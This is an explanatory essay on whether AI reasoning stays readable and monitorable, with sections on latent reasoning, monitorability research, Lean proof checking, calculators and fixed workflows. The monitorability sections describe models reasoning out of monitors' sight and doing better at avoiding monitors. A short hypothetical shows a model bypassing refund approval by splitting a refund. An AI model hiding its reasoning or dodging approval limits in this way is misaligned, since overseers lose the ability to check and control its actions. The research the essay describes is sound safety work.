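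A model can't do this without training, so the researchers removed the written steps gradually. For 23 × 17, the training would go as follows:

1. The model learns from the full solution, with all three lines of working.
2. Vectors replace the first line. The model still has to write "23 × 7 = 161", the final sum and the answer.
3. Vectors replace the first two lines, and then all three.
4. Only the question, the vectors and "391" remain.

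At every stage, training scores only the remaining text. The vectors can therefore hold any information that helps the model predict that text, whether or not the information resembles the missing line.

The researchers trained GPT-2 in this way and compared it with versions that wrote out their reasoning or answered immediately. The figures in brackets are the average number of tokens and vectors the model generated per question.

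| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 16.5% | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 76.7% | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) |

Models did better at arithmetic when they reasoned in words, and better at planning when they reasoned in vectors. Hao and colleagues found signs that a vector could represent several possible paths at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

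The vectors were partly readable. For a problem that came down to 3 × 3 × 60, the researchers converted the first vector into words, and the most likely ones included "180" and "9", both intermediate results. But this is an explanation made after the fact, and it works best when someone already knows which numbers to expect.

Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning, so the table doesn't show which is better at equal compute. Later results are mixed. CODI, a 2025 method that trains the vectors to imitate a written solution, came close to written reasoning on school maths with GPT-2, but was about 6 percentage points behind with a model of one billion parameters. CODI also used fewer steps than written reasoning.

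*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. It trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason with blends of words instead of single words. These models were about as accurate as ordinary models when given one attempt, and more likely to succeed at least once when given 32. The best results came from training with blends and then using ordinary words when the model was in use. At these sizes, none of the three papers gives a developer a strong reason to give up readable text.

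### What OpenAI changed in GPT-6 Astra

The nearest known case at a leading laboratory is less radical than Coconut. In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, running some of its layers more than once before producing each token. If a 60-layer model ran 40 of its layers twice, it would take 100 sequential steps per token instead of 60. It would still write tokens and read them back, but it would need fewer of them.

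Researchers call reasoning that never appears in readable words "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reported change as a small but potentially significant step towards it. The change is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that the model used recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on long problems.

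*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says OpenAI disputes the report that a new technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was not deliberate. In Astra's system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

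### The effect of better pretraining

Written reasoning could become less necessary even if developers never changed the architecture. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Monitorability is how well someone can identify features of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The researchers tracked how well a model solves problems without writing and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, as indirect signs that monitorability might be falling.

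They found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model is the network after pretraining on text and before any further training, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A loss (prediction error) of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning.

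Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Lower perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so a developer can't avoid this effect just by rejecting Coconut or recurrent depth. Pachocki also lists better pretraining as one reason OpenAI can rely less on models' written reasoning than before.

The relationship is partly a correlation, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and differ in other ways. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the relationship and asks every frontier laboratory to publish its base models' perplexities alongside their time horizons without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done so. Data from several laboratories would help show whether perplexity itself matters or only happens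 to fall at the same time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported a similar trend on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. AISI gave models maths problems and allowed no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models AISI had tested before solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes.

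AISI's figures cover only maths, and the follow-up to Redwood's study covers 37 benchmarks in different subjects, but both estimates for Astra are several times higher than those for earlier models. AISI also found that recent models do better in tests of avoiding monitors. In May it had predicted that the conditions for oversight would erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in their technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these conditions are weakening faster than they expected.

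### Proposals to keep the reasoning readable

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a proposal, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025). They described readable reasoning as an opportunity that might not last, and accepted that monitoring it would miss some misbehaviour. They asked developers to measure how informative the text is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If a new architecture improved test scores but moved reasoning out of the text, the published results would then show that the text had become less informative.

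To act on this, developers need an agreed measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test. An intervention test changes something in the prompt and asks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. A process test checks whether the text reveals how the model solved the problem. An outcome-property test checks whether it reveals something about the finished work, such as a shortcut in a program. The score is

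share of real cases the monitor catches × share of harmless cases it clears.

A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cases it should flag and clears 90 percent of the rest scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. Guan and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026) so that other developers could report comparable results.

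OpenAI has also suggested how a developer could pay for readable reasoning. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), it found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The price is extra compute each time the model runs. In an invented example, a model with 400 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion needs 6,000. Running a model takes roughly

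2 × parameters × tokens

operations, or 800 trillion for the large model and 1,200 trillion for the small one. The developer pays 50 percent more to have six times as much text to read. This is a form of interpretability tax, and much smaller than the multiples of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models. But it buys much less, because the network that writes the text stays opaque. It also works only on problems that the smaller model can solve at all, which excludes the hardest ones, where a developer has most reason to use the larger model.

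Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe another option, an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the average of

log₂ (probability of the output given the reasoning / probability of the output without it).

If reading the reasoning raises an answer's probability from 25 to 100 percent, the text has supplied log₂ 4, or 2, bits of information. A remark such as "I will consider this carefully" supplies none. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because training had compressed it, the method improved monitoring in every case.

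The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach it to hide things. But it still puts optimization pressure on the text, and reasoning can predict an answer without naming its cause. In the experiment with hints, a passage that argued for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor would score well. The improvements Bakker and Anwar report are encouraging, but they don't rule out this kind of omission.

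The 2025 proposal has had mixed results so far. Pachocki helped to write it, and OpenAI measured and published the decline in Astra's monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice turns the proposal's request for reports into a filing to the AI Office, so such measurements may also have to go to a regulator in Europe. But OpenAI released Astra despite the decline. It added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant compute. When Astra came out, Korbak, who led the proposal, said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

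### Comparison with the speech dictionary

Written reasoning resembles the pronunciation dictionary in speech recognition. Both put an intermediate stage of a computation into symbols people can read, and both made up for something the network could not yet do alone. At Google, the dictionary made almost no difference with a weaker network and increased errors with a stronger one. Astra's results without written reasoning suggest that language models are also coming to need it less, at least on problems that take people less than an hour.

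The comparison is also weaker because a chain of thought explains less about a model's answer than the dictionary explained about a recogniser's output. A recogniser with a dictionary could output a word only through its entry, so the entry was a true part of the explanation. A model's answer need not depend on its written reasoning in this way. When the model produces a token, it can use the internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens as well as the words themselves, so a cause can affect the answer without ever appearing in the text.

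The same freedom gives developers less reason to remove the text. The dictionary kept the rest of the audio from reaching the later stages, whereas written reasoning adds steps to the computation without blocking other information. People also give better language models longer projects, while a voice search is no harder now than it was in 2017. A model that can do 40 minutes of maths without writing still needs notes for a week's work. Many of those notes go to people, tools or other models, so they are likely to stay in words. However, Pachocki points out that developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which brings back the pressure on the text that OpenAI tries to avoid.

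Written reasoning can lose its importance without anyone deleting it, whereas Google's engineers knew when they had removed the dictionary because it was a separate file. A model may keep producing fluent steps for problems it no longer needs them to solve, and a reader can't tell this from the text alone. Finding out requires the kind of test that Redwood and AISI ran, which removes the text and measures how much the model can still do.

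## Proof checkers, calculators and handwritten workflows around language models

Ordinary software outside a language model is easier to trust than the model's chain of thought, because people can read the software's code and test it separately. Proof checkers test the model's answers, calculators do its arithmetic, and handwritten workflows set the order of its steps.

### How Lean checks a proof

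Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from basic rules of logic, whereas a proof in a journal skips steps that an expert can fill in.

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* uses the example "if p and q are true, then q and p are true". One proof is

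fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

Here h is a proof of "p and q", made up of a proof of p (h.left) and a proof of q (h.right). The function returns these two proofs in the opposite order, which gives a proof of "q and p". Lean works out the type of the result and compares it with the statement. If someone wrote ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ by mistake, the result would be a proof of "p and q", and Lean would reject it because the types would not match.

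A small program called the kernel makes this comparison. Much larger programs, including language models, can help find a proof, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. *What is the kernel?* explains that a user can therefore ignore possible bugs in the search and rely only on the kernel. The kernel is also small enough for other programmers to write their own versions and check the same proof independently.

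### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it because of a programming error. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a week-old version of the main independent kernel also accepted it, because of an unrelated error that its developers had just fixed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

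Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a user can run all of them on the same proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it is consistent, so it should never accept a contradiction. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the kernel and the consistency proof under close human supervision. The guarantee still depends on the set theory behind the proof and on the software that turns the kernel's code into a running program. To guard against faults in that software, the developers translated con-leche into another programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to affect both versions.

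Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code, because they may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions, and that it uses only permitted axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof.

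### Checking what the statement means

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement says what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives this example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and both sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally required n to be both above 3 and below 3, the statement would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

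Some statements take a long time to read. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He thought Axiom's formal proof was the best evidence that the statement was right.

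The formal code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but Xena found that its Lean code covered only a corollary.

A Lean proof may differ from the written proof even when both prove the same statement. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this is true of the Lean proof OpenAI released with its result on the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as the kernel accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty or unclear step with a different argument. The theorem would still be proved, but people would be reading a different argument from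 the one Lean checked. The written proof would then have the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation.

### From finding proofs to checking them

In 2024, Google DeepMind used formal software to find proofs as well as check them. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems it entered in the Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of them, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that draws conclusions from fixed rules of geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 solved that year's geometry problem within 19 seconds by adding a new point, which created several pairs of similar triangles and made the proof possible.

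AlphaProof worked on the other problems in Lean. It combined a language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. The model proposed answers, and the system searched through possible Lean steps to prove or disprove them. Each proof that Lean verified was used to train the model, which could therefore learn from millions of problems without a person checking its proofs. Google DeepMind chose this approach partly because models that reasoned in ordinary language often produced plausible but incorrect steps.

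People first had to translate the olympiad problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold medal threshold.

A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points (Google DeepMind, 2025). It read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported the same score for a model that used no code or external tools. People marked both sets of answers. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score.

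Olympiad answers are short enough for experts to mark, but the research proofs of 2026 were much harder to check by hand. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, so computer scientists expect no fast algorithm to do so. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean version.

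On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this level of checking far stricter than a journal would normally require. VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways to reduce a square table of numbers to a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

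Formal proof systems such as Lean are now used mainly for verification rather than search, at least in the best-known results. AlphaProof used Lean for both and could move only through valid Lean steps, whereas the newer models wrote papers in ordinary language with a formal version alongside. A model that can translate its own work into Lean can still use the checker to find errors while it is looking for a proof.

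Unlike the pronunciation dictionary, proof checkers have become much more useful as models improved, because the models removed most of the labour that had kept people from using them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November, the company could do the same work in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

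### Correct proofs that few people understand

A proof can pass the kernel's check before anyone understands it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. In messages that Aaronson published, she described a strange recursive construction and often irrelevant citations. She had to ask an OpenAI model to assemble one basic claim from pieces scattered through the paper.

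The formal versions are no easier to read as a whole. An Anthropic model's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean. In Lipton's terms, a person could follow any single step but could not simulate the whole proof. Even running the checker can be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

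Formal proof checking is still valuable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed, including three of OpenAI's October papers that contained a sign error. Formal checking also finds human mistakes. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. But Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years.

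### Calculators and the numbers they receive

A calculator also gives a reliable result, but only for the formula and numbers it receives. Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the MELD 3.0 score of the woman in the earlier liver example. The right answer is 25, and the model could get it wrong in several ways.

| Mistake | Score | Would a calculator prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the original MELD formula | 20 | Only if the model selects a calculator with the right formula |
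| It takes an old bilirubin result of 2.0 from the notes instead of the current 4.0 | 23 | No |
| It adds the correction for low sodium with high bilirubin instead of subtracting it | 29 | Yes |

In 2024, Nikhil Khandekar and colleagues introduced MedCalc-Bench, a test of 55 medical calculations based on more than 1,000 patient notes. The best model, GPT-4, got 50.9 percent right when given one worked example. The models used wrong formulas, took wrong values from the notes and made arithmetic errors.

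A later paper, *From Scores to Steps* (2025), cleaned up the test and marked the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o scored 62.7 percent when only the final answer counted and 43.6 percent when every step had to be right, so nearly a third of its accepted final answers involved a mistake along the way. This can happen because the original marking allows small numerical differences, so an answer based on a slightly wrong input may still pass.

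*Large Language Model Agents Can Use Tools to Perform Clinical Calculations* (Goodell et al., 2025) used 48 calculation tasks to compare models working alone with models able to look up information, run code or use a calculator built for the task. The purpose-built calculators reduced error rates the most, from 64 to 4.8 percent for a GPT model and from 88 to 16 percent for a Llama model.

A plausible reason is that running code only does the arithmetic, while a purpose-built calculator also supplies the formula. The remaining errors must then come from other steps, such as choosing the wrong calculator or misreading a value. The Llama model still failed more than three times as often as the GPT model, even though both had the same calculators.

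These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Arithmetic is probably a smaller problem now, given how much mathematics GPT-6 Astra can do without written working. A calculator would still help a doctor check the model's inputs, because the request sent to it lists the values the model chose. The doctor can compare a bilirubin of 2.0, for example, with the latest blood test. The calculator certainly used that value to compute its result, whereas a model may not use the numbers it writes in its chain of thought. The model could still copy the result wrongly into its answer, unless the software displays the result directly.

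### Workflows that fix the order of steps

A handwritten workflow is a program that calls a language model at set points and decides what happens next. Agentless, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a well-known example for repairing software. Its program takes each reported bug through the same stages:

1. The model picks out suspicious files, then narrows the search to particular functions and lines.
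2. It writes many possible corrections.
3. The program runs tests on the corrections and selects one.

The alternative is an agent, in which the model chooses each action itself. It might run the program first, read an error message and then choose which file to open. An agent can change its plan when a result is unexpected, but it can also repeat the same steps without making progress or stop without running the tests.

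In early results, the handwritten workflow did better than agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Agentless solved 38.8 percent with GPT-4o, while SWE-agent, which let the same model choose its steps, solved 23.2 percent. With the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless solved 50.8 percent and Anthropic's minimal agent, which used little more than a command line and a file-editing tool, solved 49 percent.

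The workflow's lead thus fell from 15.6 points to 1.8 with a stronger model. The comparison was uncontrolled, because the two agents had different designs and Agentless could choose among many attempts while Anthropic's agent made one. In 2025, SWE-agent's developers released a version with about 100 lines of central code and no tool except the command line. It solved about 65 percent of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4, and later more than 74 percent with newer models. These scores show that models no longer needed a workflow like Agentless's to do well on this test. The workflow had not necessarily become harmful, because Agentless might also have improved with the same models.

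More controlled evidence comes from systems in which researchers give several copies of a model fixed roles and divide a task among them. *Single-Agent or Multi-Agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (2025) compared such systems with a single agent on a range of tasks and found that their advantage shrank as the models improved. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a task.

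The type of task also mattered. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a central coordinator raised performance by about 81 percent on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. These studies tested the division of labour rather than a fixed order of steps, so they support the trend in software repair only indirectly.

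Companies also use workflows to control what a model can do, even when the workflow doesn't improve performance. Suppose a shop's program lets a model recommend refunds but sends any refund above £100 to a member of staff for approval. The shop may still want this step even if a better model makes better recommendations. However, the model can bypass approval if it has direct access to the payment system or can split a £300 refund into three smaller ones.

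### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

Each of these parts still provides the same guarantee when a developer replaces the model with a newer one. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a person, AlphaProof or a later system wrote the proof. A circuit traced inside a network, by contrast, may not exist in the next version. But the external parts are stable because they don't examine the model's own reasoning.

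| Part | What it guarantees if it works correctly | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the permitted axioms | How the model found the proof, and why its main idea works |
| Calculator | The result is right for the chosen formula and inputs | Why the model chose that formula and those inputs |
| Handwritten workflow | The program runs the steps in the set order and enforces any limits that the model can't bypass | How the model reached its decision within each step |
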